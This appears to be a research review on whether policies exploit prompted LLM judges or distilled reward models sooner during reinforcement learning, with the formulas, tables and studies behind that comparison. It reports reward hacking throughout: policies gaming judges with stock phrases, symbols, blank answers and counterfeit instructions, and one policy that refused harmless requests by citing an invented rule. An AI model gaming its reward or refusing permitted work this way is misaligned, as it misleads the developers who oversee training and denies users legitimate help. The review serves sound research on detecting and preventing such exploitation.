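# Whether prompted judges or distilled reward models are exploited faster in training

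## The two kinds of reward and how the speed of exploitation is measured

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback trains a language model on scores from another model. Developers use it where human raters would cost too much and no program can check the answer, as with summaries, advice or essays. The model being trained, called the policy, writes outputs, the other model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Because the scoring model makes mistakes, the policy can raise its score by writing better outputs or by writing outputs that the scoring model overrates. Researchers call it exploitation, or reward hacking, when scoring errors raise the reward while the outputs get no better or get worse.

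The scores can come from a prompted judge, a language model with grading instructions that the training program queries on every output, or from a distilled reward model, which developers train to reproduce a judge's labels and then query in the judge's place. It is not obvious which one a policy exploits sooner, partly because "sooner" has several meanings, which can give different answers.

### Two routes from judgment to reward

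In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of reward on the same task, summarizing Reddit posts. To build the distilled reward model, they first gave the judge, a version of Google's PaLM 2, a post and two summaries of it. They used the probabilities it assigned to the tokens "1" and "2" as its preference, for example 0.6 to 0.4. Judges, especially small ones, tend to favor one position, so they ran each comparison twice with the order of the summaries swapped and averaged the results. Then they trained a small PaLM 2 model to score each summary so that the difference between two scores reproduced the judge's preference. The judge labeled all the pairs before reinforcement learning began, and during it only the small model scored the policy's outputs.

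The direct route uses the judge's grade as the reward, without a reward model. The policy writes a summary, and the program prompts the judge to grade it from 1 to 10. Lee and colleagues averaged the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, rather than taking the most likely grade. For example, probabilities of 0.2 for a 6, 0.5 for a 7 and 0.3 for an 8 give 7.1. They then rescaled the average to lie between −1 and 1.

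A live judge is one that the program queries at every step. Its weights stay frozen, as do those of the distilled reward model in most experiments, so an error that the policy finds at step 50 is still there at step 500. However, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a variant of its training method that keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, with 10% of older data mixed in.

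*DeepSeekMath* also introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that much of the recent work uses to update the policy from reward scores. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of outputs, often eight, and the reward scores them all. An output's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The algorithm makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward. If seven outputs tie and one scores higher, the highest has an advantage of √7, about 2.6, whether it leads by four points or by a tenth of a point, so a slight overrating can affect training as much as a large one. If all eight tie, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the quality of the signal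 depends on the size of the group and the diversity of its rewards. Standard GRPO also includes a penalty on KL distance, a measure in nats of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point, but many experiments on exploitation omit it.

### What the comparison bundles together

Replacing a prompted judge with a distilled reward model changes several things at once. Developers fit the reward model's weights to a particular set of labelled outputs, whereas the judge has only its general training and a prompt. The form of the output usually changes too. Most distilled reward models end in a scalar head, a final layer that produces one number and no text, while a judge generates tokens and may write out its reasoning before the grade.

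A distilled reward model can still be a text generator. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on the labels of a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, and kept them as text generators. Some of these models gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. Both kinds are distilled reward models because they learned from a judge's labels and then replaced it. Since their training was roughly the same, the experiments can isolate the effect of reasoning fairly well, but they cannot show the effect of the training itself.

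A prompted judge can give grades almost as fine as a reward model's. Whole-number grades produce many ties, but Lee and colleagues averaged the possible grades, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it, which removes most of the difference. Liu and colleagues did the same.

Model size is harder to keep constant. Labelling happens once, so a developer can use a large judge for it, whereas a live judge has to grade every output of the run. In the main experiments of Lee and colleagues, the labeller was PaLM 2 Large and the reward model was PaLM 2 Extra-Small. As labellers, the large model agreed with human preferences on 78.0% of summary pairs and the extra-small model on 62.7%. If both kinds of reward use the same amount of compute during the run, the comparison is therefore between a small model trained on good labels and a small prompted judge. If the same model serves as both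 live judge and labeller, the comparison is usually between that large model and a small one trained on its labels.

A reward model's labels can also go out of date, because it typically learns from outputs of the initial policy. As training moves the policy away from those outputs, the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its training set, a problem that Lee and colleagues call staleness. They present the live judge as a solution, and it does score new outputs without relying on a fixed set of labels. But it may be just as wrong about unfamiliar text as any other model.

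The experiment by Lee and colleagues that comes closest to a clean comparison used PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the live judge in one run and as both labeller and reward model in the other. Human raters preferred the policy trained with the live judge in 60% of pairs. Lee and colleagues correctly write that the runs differ only in the reward function, but the two reward functions differ in their training, their form, the age of their labels and the question they answer (which of two summaries is better, or how good a single summary is). The raters also saw only the finished policies. The live judge's policy could have been better because its reward was exploited later, was exploited less, or was more accurate from the start.

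### Gold evaluators

Exploitation can be defined only relative to some measure of true quality, which experimenters call the gold evaluator. This can be an answer key, a stronger model or a group of human raters, and it grades the policy's outputs but never supplies the reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established the setup that later experiments followed. Human grades for a whole training curve would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of outputs and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then trained the policy against the smaller models and used the large one as the gold evaluator.

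The choice of gold evaluator decides which errors an experiment can detect. Write T for an output's true quality, J for the judge's score and M for the score of a reward model distilled from that judge, all on one scale. The distilled model's error is then

M − T = (M − J) + (J − T).

Gao and colleagues, and later Liu and colleagues, treated the labeller as the truth, so J − T was zero by definition and they measured only the loss in copying. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting excludes the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured J − T but had no distilled model. His prompted judges scored answers to grade-school mathematics problems without seeing the reference answers, and he used an answer key as the gold evaluator. An experiment comparing the two kinds of reward needs to measure both J − T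 and the loss in copying, with a gold evaluator that is independent of the judge.

A distilled model need not be worse than the judge, even though it has two sources of error and the judge has one, because the two errors can cancel. The clearest case is when the judge overrates an odd string that never occurred among the labelled outputs, so the reward model did not learn the same weakness.

| Study and reward | Trained on labels | Output | Reasons first | Gold evaluator |
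|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | yes | single number | no | 6-billion-parameter reward model |
| Lee and colleagues, distilled | yes | single number | no | human raters |
| Lee and colleagues, live | no | weighted grade, 1 to 10 | no | human raters |
| Liu and colleagues, non-reasoning | yes | weighted grade, 0 to 9 | no | gpt-oss-120b |
| Liu and colleagues, reasoning | yes | weighted grade, 0 to 9 | yes | gpt-oss-120b |
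| Wang | no | rescaled odds of "Yes" | no | answer key |

A gold evaluator can be wrong. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained on their reasoning judges kept scoring higher with gpt-oss-120b as the gold evaluator, which by the formal definition means no exploitation. But when they read the outputs of the most successful policy, they found that it had refused harmless requests by citing an invented rule. Scoring against an answer key can also go wrong. Wang checked 300 answers that the judge had accepted and the key had marked wrong, and found that 5.7% had been marked wrong because the program that extracts the final number made an error.

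### The overoptimization curve

As the policy in Gao and colleagues' experiments trained, its true quality first rose and then fell, while the reward it was training on kept rising. This pattern is overoptimization. For reinforcement learning they fitted the gain in true quality over the starting policy with

R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL distance, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. They arrived at the formula by trying several forms and keeping the one that fitted and extrapolated best, and they warn that it probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

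Dividing by d makes the constants easier to read. The gain per unit of distance is α − β ln d, which equals α at d = 1 and drops by β every time the distance grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. To find the peak, set the slope to zero. The slope is α − β ln d − β, so ln d = α/β − 1 at the peak, and

d = exp(α/β − 1).

At the peak distance, α − β ln d equals β, so the gain is R = βd. The gain falls to zero at e times the peak distance, where ln d = α/β.

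Take two rewards with invented coefficients.

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| α and β | 1.0 and 0.3 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| True gain at d = 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| True gain at d = 3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Peak | d = 10.3 (106 nats) | d = 20.1 (404 nats) |
| True gain at the peak | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| True gain at d = 20.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Gain gone at | d = 28.0 | d = 54.6 |

Reward A is ahead until d = 7.4, where the curves cross. Reward B starts more slowly, but the policy exploits it later, so a developer who compared the two in a short run would wrongly choose A. The peak distance is also very sensitive to the coefficients because they sit in an exponent. With α held at 1, cutting β from 0.3 to 0.25 nearly doubles it.

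Gao and colleagues link α to noise in the reward, which lowers it because some of the optimization selects outputs that scored too high by chance. They attribute β mostly to outputs that have drifted beyond the reward model's training data, where high scores no longer reliably indicate high quality. In their fits, β fell as reward models got larger, while α hardly changed. Their experiments used only trained reward models, so they give no values for a prompted judge, which may well differ from a distilled model in both constants.

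The curve seems to apply beyond the setting that produced it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. They used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality, and the same formula had half the error of a quadratic fit.

It also gives a rough estimate of how much fresh labels help. Suppose developers retrain the reward model k times, each round covers a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same. The rounds then add up to d(α − β ln d + β ln k), which is βd ln k more than a single round over the same distance. For Reward A at its old peak, four rounds would add 4.3 to the original 3.1. Gao and colleagues offer the formula as an extrapolation and expect it to break down when the rounds become too short. Still, it shows how much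 of the decline in their model comes from staleness rather than noise, which retraining doesn't reduce.

How the curve depends on the number of labels was a gap in that work. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, address it with a bound. In their simplified model a policy at KL distance K, informed by M comparisons, can gain at most

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

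where σ is the spread of true quality among possible outputs and p is the share of those outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Even with p at 1, their largest set of 300,000 comparisons supports only about 13 nats of useful distance. Doubling the ceiling on the gain would take roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons. The form √min{log M, K} fitted their experiments closely, though these selected or reweighted outputs and did not run reinforcement learning. A live judge escapes this particular ceiling, because it delivers new judgments for as long as training lasts. What those judgments reveal more and more exactly is J, however, and the distance from J to T remains.

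### Steps, distance, peak and plateau

The step at which true quality begins to fall is an unreliable measure of how quickly a reward is exploited, because it also depends on how fast the reward moves the policy. Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues saw KL distance grow roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grows at a nearly constant rate. If Reward A increases d by 0.05 per step and Reward B by 0.125, A's peak comes at step 206 and B's at step 161. B then fails in fewer steps, even though it lasts longer when measured by distance. Such differences can easily arise. Under GRPO, for example, a reward that often gives tied scores moves the policy slowly, so it may appear robust when it is only uninformative.

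KL distance corrects for this only in part. Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare different optimization methods. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, reaches a KL distance of only about 6 nats at n = 1,000, while reinforcement learning needed a far larger distance both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. A policy can also change in ways that affect neither the reward nor true quality, and these changes still add to the distance. Comparing two rewards under the same algorithm is fairer, but one reward may cause more such changes than the other.

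Sometimes there is no peak to time. In Wang's experiments no combination of policy and judge raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than 0.04, although the judges accepted more and more of the answers. (Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model, carried out the computations and wrote the manuscript under his direction.) He therefore tracked the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts, with each judge's threshold set so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start. His fooled fraction is the rise in that rate as a share of the room it had to rise:

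h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀),

where FPR₀ is the rate before training. A judge that goes from accepting 45% of wrong answers to accepting 91% has an h of 0.84. Onset is the first step at which h reaches a threshold, 0.3 or 0.5, and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows. The plateau is the average of h over steps 101 to 150.

Onset and plateau can rank the same two judges differently. Wang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against two 3-billion-parameter judges, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. h reached 0.5 after about 37 steps against the Qwen judge and about 45 against the Llama judge, but it plateaued at 0.65 for Qwen and 0.80 for Llama. The policy therefore took longer to fool the Llama judge but eventually fooled it more often. These figures are averages of only four and two runs, respectively. The difference in onset also depends on the threshold.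 With a smaller policy, h reached 0.3 after 17 steps against the Qwen judge and 19 against the Llama judge, but it reached 0.5 after 26 and 39 steps.

The fooled fraction counts only the increase, so h starts at zero for a judge that already accepts half of all wrong answers, just as it does for a judge that accepts none. A reward can also still be useful after onset. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, h passed 0.3 before accuracy on the training outputs had peaked, although in the runs he checked, most of the gain after that point came from the policy settling on answers it already favoured.

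The most useful measure depends on whether the developer has a reliable gold evaluator. A developer who has one can stop training when the gold score peaks, and should prefer the reward with the higher peak. The steps and distance only measure how much optimization it takes to reach that peak. A developer without a gold evaluator won't notice the peak and will keep training past it, so a late onset and a low plateau of exploitation matter more than a high peak.

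## The case that distilled reward models are exploited sooner

A policy can exploit the judge's errors whether it trains against the judge directly or against a distilled copy. Distillation adds further errors to exploit wherever the labels were too few or too noisy to show how the judge would score an output.

Gao and colleagues give a formula that shows what the extra error costs. Suppose the reward equals true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. When optimization raises the reward by one point, true quality then rises on average by

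V / (V + N),

where V is the variance of true quality and N the variance of the noise. With V at 1 and the judge's noise at 0.25, 80% of each point is real. If copying adds another 0.25 of independent noise, the share falls to 67%. Noise of this kind only makes the reward less efficient, however. True quality would still rise for as long as the reward did, so noise alone cannot produce a peak followed by a decline.

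A distilled reward model can be exploited sooner because its training labels go stale. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. Suppose that longer answers were better throughout the labelled outputs, so the reward model learned to give them higher scores. The policy then writes longer and longer answers until they exceed anything in the training set, and the score keeps rising although the extra length has stopped helping. A judge used during training would score these answers directly and might mark them down, but the distilled model relies on labels the judge made before the policy wrote them.

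Distilled reward models also tend to be smaller than their judges. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) trains a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on GPT-4's labels, and the score-only judges of Liu and colleagues were also smaller than their labeller. Finally, a scalar head almost never gives two outputs the same score, so it ranks even answers that a judge would grade equally. If that ranking depends on phrasing, the policy learns to use the phrasing that scores higher.

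These last two points are weaker, because size and score format are choices. A developer can distil into a large model, and a live judge can average its possible grades, as Lee and colleagues' judge did. Copying errors and staleness are harder to avoid, so the argument rests mostly on them.

### Reward-model size and the number of labels

The classic evidence on both size and labels comes from Gao and colleagues, who used GPT-3 models throughout. To study size, they held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons, and varied the reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. α was the same for every size, and β fell roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, so a smaller reward model reaches its peak at a shorter distance. The peak is also lower if α exceeds β.

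To test the effect of the number of labels, they held the reward model at 12 million parameters. More comparisons gave higher true quality and less overoptimization, although α and β followed no clean curve. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve true quality, but a single pass over four times as many improved it substantially. This is fairly good news for distillation, because a judge can supply new comparisons much more cheaply than people can, by a factor of more than ten according to Lee and colleagues.

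A large policy does not seem to exploit a small reward model sooner than a smaller policy does. Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model and found that true quality peaked at almost the same KL distance. They tried only those two sizes, but on this evidence the reward model's own size matters more than its size relative to the policy's.

The result on labels has held up in newer models. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained reward models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on the labels of two larger reward models, whose average score also served as the gold evaluator. They put the reward and the gold score on a common scale and computed the unbacked share of the reward gain,

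1 − (gain in gold score) / (gain in reward).

An unbacked share of 0 means all of the gain is real, and a share above 1 means true quality has fallen. With best-of-n sampling at n = 64, the unbacked share was 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs, 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000. Selecting from 64 outputs moves the distribution by at most about 3.2 nats with any reward model, so these figures compare the reward models at nearly equal optimization. They don't show the effect of model size, which hardly varied. A developer can't always fix the problem by scaling up, because reward models usually start from large pretrained models, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out.

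These results show that a poor copy of the labeller is easier to exploit than a good one. Gao and colleagues never trained a policy on the labeller itself, so their curves don't show how much easier even the best copy is to exploit than the labeller.

### Direct scoring against a distilled copy

Lee and colleagues did train on the labeller, using it as a live judge. In their same-size comparison on summarization, part of the live judge's lead came from longer summaries. The corrected rates below estimate what the raters would have chosen between summaries of equal length.

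| Comparison on summarization | Preferred | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Live judge over starting policy | 74% | 65% |
| Distilled copy of the same judge over starting policy | 68% | 59% |
| Live judge over distilled copy | 60% | 56% |
| Distilled copy of PaLM 2 Large over starting policy | 71% | 59% |

The small live judge therefore did at least as well as a reward model that learned from a far larger judge. The result was similar for helpful dialogue. Raters preferred the policy trained with the live judge over the starting policy in 66% of cases, compared with 63% for the policy trained with a reward model distilled from PaLM 2 Large. Lee and colleagues did not distil the small judge for dialogue, so only their summarization results compare live and distilled versions of the same judge.

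The paper suggests that the distilled reward model may be exploited sooner because it copies the judge imperfectly or because it becomes outdated as the policy changes, but the experiment cannot separate these two causes. Retraining the reward model periodically would have separated them, but the paper sets this option aside as too slow.

The labels are another possible cause. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the small judge chose the same position both times in 56% of pairs. Averaging the two orders turns many of these verdicts into near-ties, which teach a reward model very little. The live judge graded one summary at a time, so position could not bias its scores. Its advantage may therefore have existed before policy training began, in which case staleness contributed little to it.

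Distilling the small judge into a reward model did not obviously reduce its accuracy. The reward model trained on the judge's labels agreed with human preferences on 66.4% of pairs, compared with 62.7% for the judge itself. The two figures come from different test sets, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that training on many noisy labels averages out some of the noise. Higher accuracy did not always lead to a better policy, however. Of two reward models trained on PaLM 2 Large's labels with different prompts, the one with 77.9% accuracy produced a worse policy than the one with 74.2%.

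Lee and colleagues' reward model also started from the same checkpoint as the policy, while the live judge was a separately instruction-tuned version, but this difference probably explains little of their result. Wang and colleagues tested whether policies find the errors of related reward models sooner, using reward models of matched accuracy. The reward models overrated outputs from their own model family by about 0.1 standard deviations, but they did so from the start. After reinforcement learning had moved the policies 4 nats, the unbacked share differed by 0.002 between related and unrelated pairs, with a 95% interval from −0.100 to 0.101.

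The larger difficulty is how Lee and colleagues chose the finished policies, which were all the raters saw. For each run they took four checkpoints with high reward, had a language model compare their outputs with the starting policy's, read a dozen examples and kept the checkpoint that looked best. A checkpoint from well past the peak would probably have failed this screening. They also suspected that reward hacking had produced the surplus full stops and spaces at the ends of summaries, and they removed these symbols before the raters saw the summaries. The 60% therefore comes closer to comparing the two policies at their peaks. It supports using the live judge if a developer can recognize the best checkpoint, but it doesn't show which reward would have failed first in an unmonitored run.

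*Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, tested both kinds of reward on moral reasoning. One arm used a 410-million-parameter reward model trained on Gemini-1.5-Pro's preferences, and the other used GPT-OSS as a live judge. Both arms lost most of what supervised training had gained. On virtue ethics, accuracy fell from 78.6% to 56.4% with the distilled model and 56.6% with the live judge, close to the untrained base model's 55.5%. On commonsense morality, it fell from 62.7% to 52.3% with the distilled model and 51.3% with the live judge. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues suspect reward hacking, but both rewards gave low scores even to good answers, and a policy can deteriorate under an uninformative reward without exploiting it. The two arms also used different judges and different amounts of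 training data, so differences of about a point are not enough to rank them.

### Exploitation in recent training runs

Recent experiments leave little doubt that policies still exploit trained reward models, including policies far larger than those of 2022. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on clinical counselling and on creative writing. The reward models had learned from human preferences, and external benchmarks served as the gold evaluators. In both tasks the reward kept rising while the benchmark score peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 in counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 in writing. The counselling policy also shows how a slight stylistic preference can spread. Opening with "Okay" is harmless in any single reply, but the share of replies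 that did so grew from almost none to about 60%.

Wang and colleagues saw true quality level off instead of falling. After 600 steps, between 41% and 66% of the gain in reward was unbacked, depending on the policy and the reward model. In one run, the unbacked share grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end, and the gold score stopped rising at step 370. They attribute the plateau to their KL penalty. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the gold score did fall, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

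*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) offers weaker support from GPT-2-sized models. It compares the answers to each prompt at successive checkpoints. In the most aggressive setting, the learned reward rose while a Claude judge's score fell in 37 of 256 cases. But the reverse happened in 30 cases, so noise in the two scores could account for much of the pattern.

None of these experiments included a parallel run with a live judge as the sole reward, so they establish that trained reward models are exploitable, but not that they are *more* exploitable than prompted judges. Baldo and colleagues come closest to that comparison with a hybrid of the two. Every five steps, a language model read recent outputs and wrote penalties for habits that the reward model seemed to score highly, and a live judge then checked every output for those habits. Counselling scores peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, a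 smaller decline from a higher peak. Fresh information about the policy's outputs evidently helped, but it reached the judge through updated instructions, whereas an ordinary live judge keeps the same instructions throughout the run.

### What fresh labels repair

If staleness is the main problem, retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs should remove most of it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over several rounds and found that overoptimization tended to decrease as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. However, with some ways of initializing the policy each round, the policy often failed to recover from overoptimization in an early round. A distilled reward model therefore need not stay stale, and if a judge supplies the labels, regular retraining takes computation but no human effort.

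Baldo and colleagues had less success. They collected outputs in which their counselling policy had used known exploits, paired them with outputs free of those exploits, and added about 15,000 such pairs to the original 30,000 or so. A policy trained against the new reward model again rose and then fell on the benchmark, and most of the exploits it found were new. This was a somewhat harsh test of retraining, because they updated the reward model only once, before a new run, and chose the preferred outputs partly by the old reward model's scores, which may have passed on some of its errors. Still, the result suggests that correcting the errors a policy has already exploited does little to stop it from finding others.

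A live judge may handle strange outputs no better than a distilled reward model. Its training data probably contained few texts written to please it. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, policies fooled judges that had never learned from a fixed set of policy outputs, so staleness cannot explain that failure.

A live judge's broader training may help more when the *prompts* change. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on one collection of preferences and then used them on prompts from another. Several methods designed to resist exploitation failed on the new prompts. For example, true quality fell during reinforcement learning with a reward model that separates quality from length. A reward model trained jointly on overall preferences and on separate ratings for qualities such as correctness and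 verbosity did much better on the same prompts. Part of the weakness therefore came from how little information a bare preference label contains, and a judge can supply richer labels just as easily.

### The missing head-to-head

No published experiment seems to have used the same judge both directly and distilled into a reward model, compared the resulting policies at equal KL distance, and graded them with an independent gold evaluator. Lee and colleagues used the same judge both ways, but did not match KL distance or track true quality during training.

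Wang and colleagues' experiment comes closest to the comparison needed here. Their ordinary runs trained a policy on a small distilled copy of the labellers, which were large trained reward models. Other runs also sent a random share of outputs to the labellers for live scoring, and some of these added a penalty for outputs that the copy had overrated. Judges from an unrelated model family preferred the ordinary policy to the starting policy in 66.6% of comparisons. With live scoring of 5% of outputs, the figure was 68.0% without the penalty and about 71% with it. Live scoring thus helped slightly, and penalizing the gap between copy and labeller helped more. Two further runs trained on the labellers' scores alone, but even those compare a large reward model with a small copy of it and don't test prompted judges.

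The compute needed for training runs is one likely reason for the gap. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes separate GRPO runs for each judge as the strongest test of a judge's value in training, but uses a knockout tournament among eight responses instead because the test would take several full runs. A tournament can show which responses a judge would reinforce at the start of training, but not what the policy would learn to write in response to that judge.

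A clean test would need three runs from the same starting policy: one with the live judge, one with a fixed copy the same size as the judge, and one with a copy that developers keep retraining on new labels. All three rewards would use equally fine-grained scores. If staleness is the main cause of early failure, the retrained copy should last about as long as the live judge, and the fixed copy should fail sooner. If both copies fail early, the loss in copying is the better explanation. Matching the distance should be easy, since Wang and colleagues already did it for their own comparisons by scoring the policy every ten steps and interpolating between the results.

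## The case that prompted judges are exploited sooner

A live judge avoids staleness, but that helps only if it gives low scores to the strange outputs that a policy drifts towards, and there are reasons to expect it to give them high scores.

A prompted judge receives its grading instructions and the policy's output as one stream of text, and its developers trained it to act on text. An output can therefore change the verdict by including remarks about it, such as a claim to be correct or an imitation of the grading instructions. A reward model with a scalar head also processes text, but it usually has no instructions for an output to imitate or override. A prompted judge has also had no training for this particular job, whereas a distilled reward model has learned from thousands of labelled outputs, many of them bad.

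The form of the reward adds to the problem. When a judge answers only yes or no, a worthless answer that it accepts earns exactly as much as a correct one. Suppose the judge accepts every correct answer and rejects every ordinary wrong one. If the policy solves a problem with probability a, an honest attempt earns a on average. A worthless answer that the judge accepts with probability m earns m, so it pays better whenever

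m > a.

With m at 0.3, the worthless answer earns more than an honest attempt on a problem that the policy solves one time in ten, but less on one that it solves half the time. GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so hard problems can reinforce the worthless answer even if honest attempts earn more on average across all problems. If it is the only accepted answer in its group, it gets the largest possible advantage. It is also easy to learn, because the same few words or symbols can be used on every problem. A scalar reward model that rates an empty answer slightly below a failed attempt would instead train the policy away from empty answers.

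A yes-or-no verdict does limit exploitation in one way, because it can't reward a worthless answer more than a correct one, whereas a scalar score usually has no ceiling. Once the policy solves most problems legitimately, exploiting a yes-or-no judge can add little to its reward.

### Verifiers for mathematics

Much of the evidence concerns verifiers, models that compare a policy's answer with a reference answer and label it correct or incorrect. Generative verifiers write an assessment before the decision, while discriminative verifiers output only the decision. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested sixteen verifiers, twelve of them general-purpose models and four fine-tuned for the task. For each of 471 mathematics problems, they submitted 13 kinds of worthless answer, including isolated symbols, random characters, false claims of correctness and counterfeit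 instructions. The table gives the share that some of the verifiers accepted.

| Verifier | Fine-tuned to check answers | Writes an assessment | Average accepted | Most successful kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | no | yes | 23.7% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | no | yes | 12.3% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | no | yes | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | yes | yes | 18.8% | 35.0% |
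| general-verifier | yes | yes | 7.7% | 28.5% |
| xVerify-0.5B | yes | no | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| xVerify-3B | yes | no | 0.4% | 1.1% |

The two discriminative verifiers, both from the xVerify family, accepted almost none of the worthless answers. Huang and colleagues made R1-Distill-Verifier by fine-tuning the DeepSeek model in the second row. (The "Distill" in the name refers to how the DeepSeek model learned to reason, not to any training as a judge.) Among genuine answers that a rule-based program had failed to match, fine-tuning raised the share of correct ones the model recognized from 49% to 62%. But it also made the model accept more of the worthless answers.

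They then used several of these verifiers as rewards to train a Qwen2.5-7B policy with GRPO and no KL penalty. The rule-based program checked each answer first, and the verifier model judged only the answers the program had rejected. This credits correct answers in unusual notation but doesn't protect against worthless answers, because the program rejects them and they all go on to the model. GPT-4o served as the gold evaluator, regrading the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint.

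With R1-Distill-Verifier, the reward matched GPT-4o's grades until about step 450. Then the reward rose sharply and the grades fell steeply, because the policy had begun to answer with single symbols or long strings of random characters. Even the best checkpoint averaged only 55.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the rule-based program alone and 57.3% for the program combined with the untuned DeepSeek model. The reward and the grades diverged at about step 400 on a second mathematics dataset and at about step 200 on general science questions, where the gap grew to roughly 0.2. The science policy scored 35.9% on a graduate-level test, slightly below its 36.4% before training.

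The run with xVerify-3B went differently.

| Step | 50 | 250 | 350 | 450 | 550 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.4326 | 0.5083 | 0.5338 | 0.5244 | 0.5555 |
| GPT-4o's grade | 0.4315 | 0.5047 | 0.5303 | 0.5232 | 0.5527 |
| Difference | 0.0011 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 | 0.0012 | 0.0029 |
| Accuracy on AIME 2024 | 6.9% | 15.2% | 17.2% | 19.3% | 21.7% |

The difference never exceeded 0.004, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, was highest at the end. The last reported step is only 100 steps past where R1-Distill-Verifier failed, so the run is stronger evidence for delayed exploitation than for immunity to it.

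Huang and colleagues give two reasons why discriminative verifiers might resist exploitation better. A generative verifier writes text before it decides, and a misleading answer can steer that text towards acceptance, whereas a discriminative verifier skips this step. A discriminative verifier is also trained only to separate correct from incorrect answers, which should teach it to ignore irrelevant features. A generative verifier learns to produce whole assessments and may pick up accidental associations with style.

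### The collapsed run

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a training run that, unlike those runs, ended with the policy fooling a prompted judge. They trained a Qwen2.5-7B policy on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a live judge that was given the reference answer and replied only yes or no. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL distance rose sharply, despite a small KL penalty. When tested on 5,000 new questions, the policy answered 94% of them with the same stock phrase, which announced a line of reasoning but gave none. The judge accepted about 90% of the policy's answers.

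The policy wrote four answers per question and went through the questions once, so the entire run took about 120,000 outputs. Huang and colleagues scored 8,192 outputs per step, so their policy took about 3.7 million outputs to exploit the fine-tuned verifier. The two runs used different algorithms and data, so the thirtyfold difference can't be attributed to the judge alone, but a policy can clearly exploit a large prompted judge quickly.

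To find out how common the weakness was, Zhao and colleagues tested a range of judges with ten empty or contentless answers on five sets of questions. Four of the answers were blank or a punctuation mark, and six were phrases that only open a solution. One of the judges was Multi-sub RM, a 7-billion-parameter model from *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025). Su, Yu and colleagues had trained it on 160,000 verdicts by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the same model that failed in the collapsed run.

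| Judge | Training for the role | Average false-positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | none | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | none | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | none | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | none | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | none | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | the same verdicts and 20,000 rejected openings | 0.1% | 2.9% |

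GPT-4o's worst case, 53.6%, also matters for Huang and colleagues' experiments, which used GPT-4o as the gold evaluator. It caught the symbols and random characters that their policy produced, but it might miss other kinds of empty answer.

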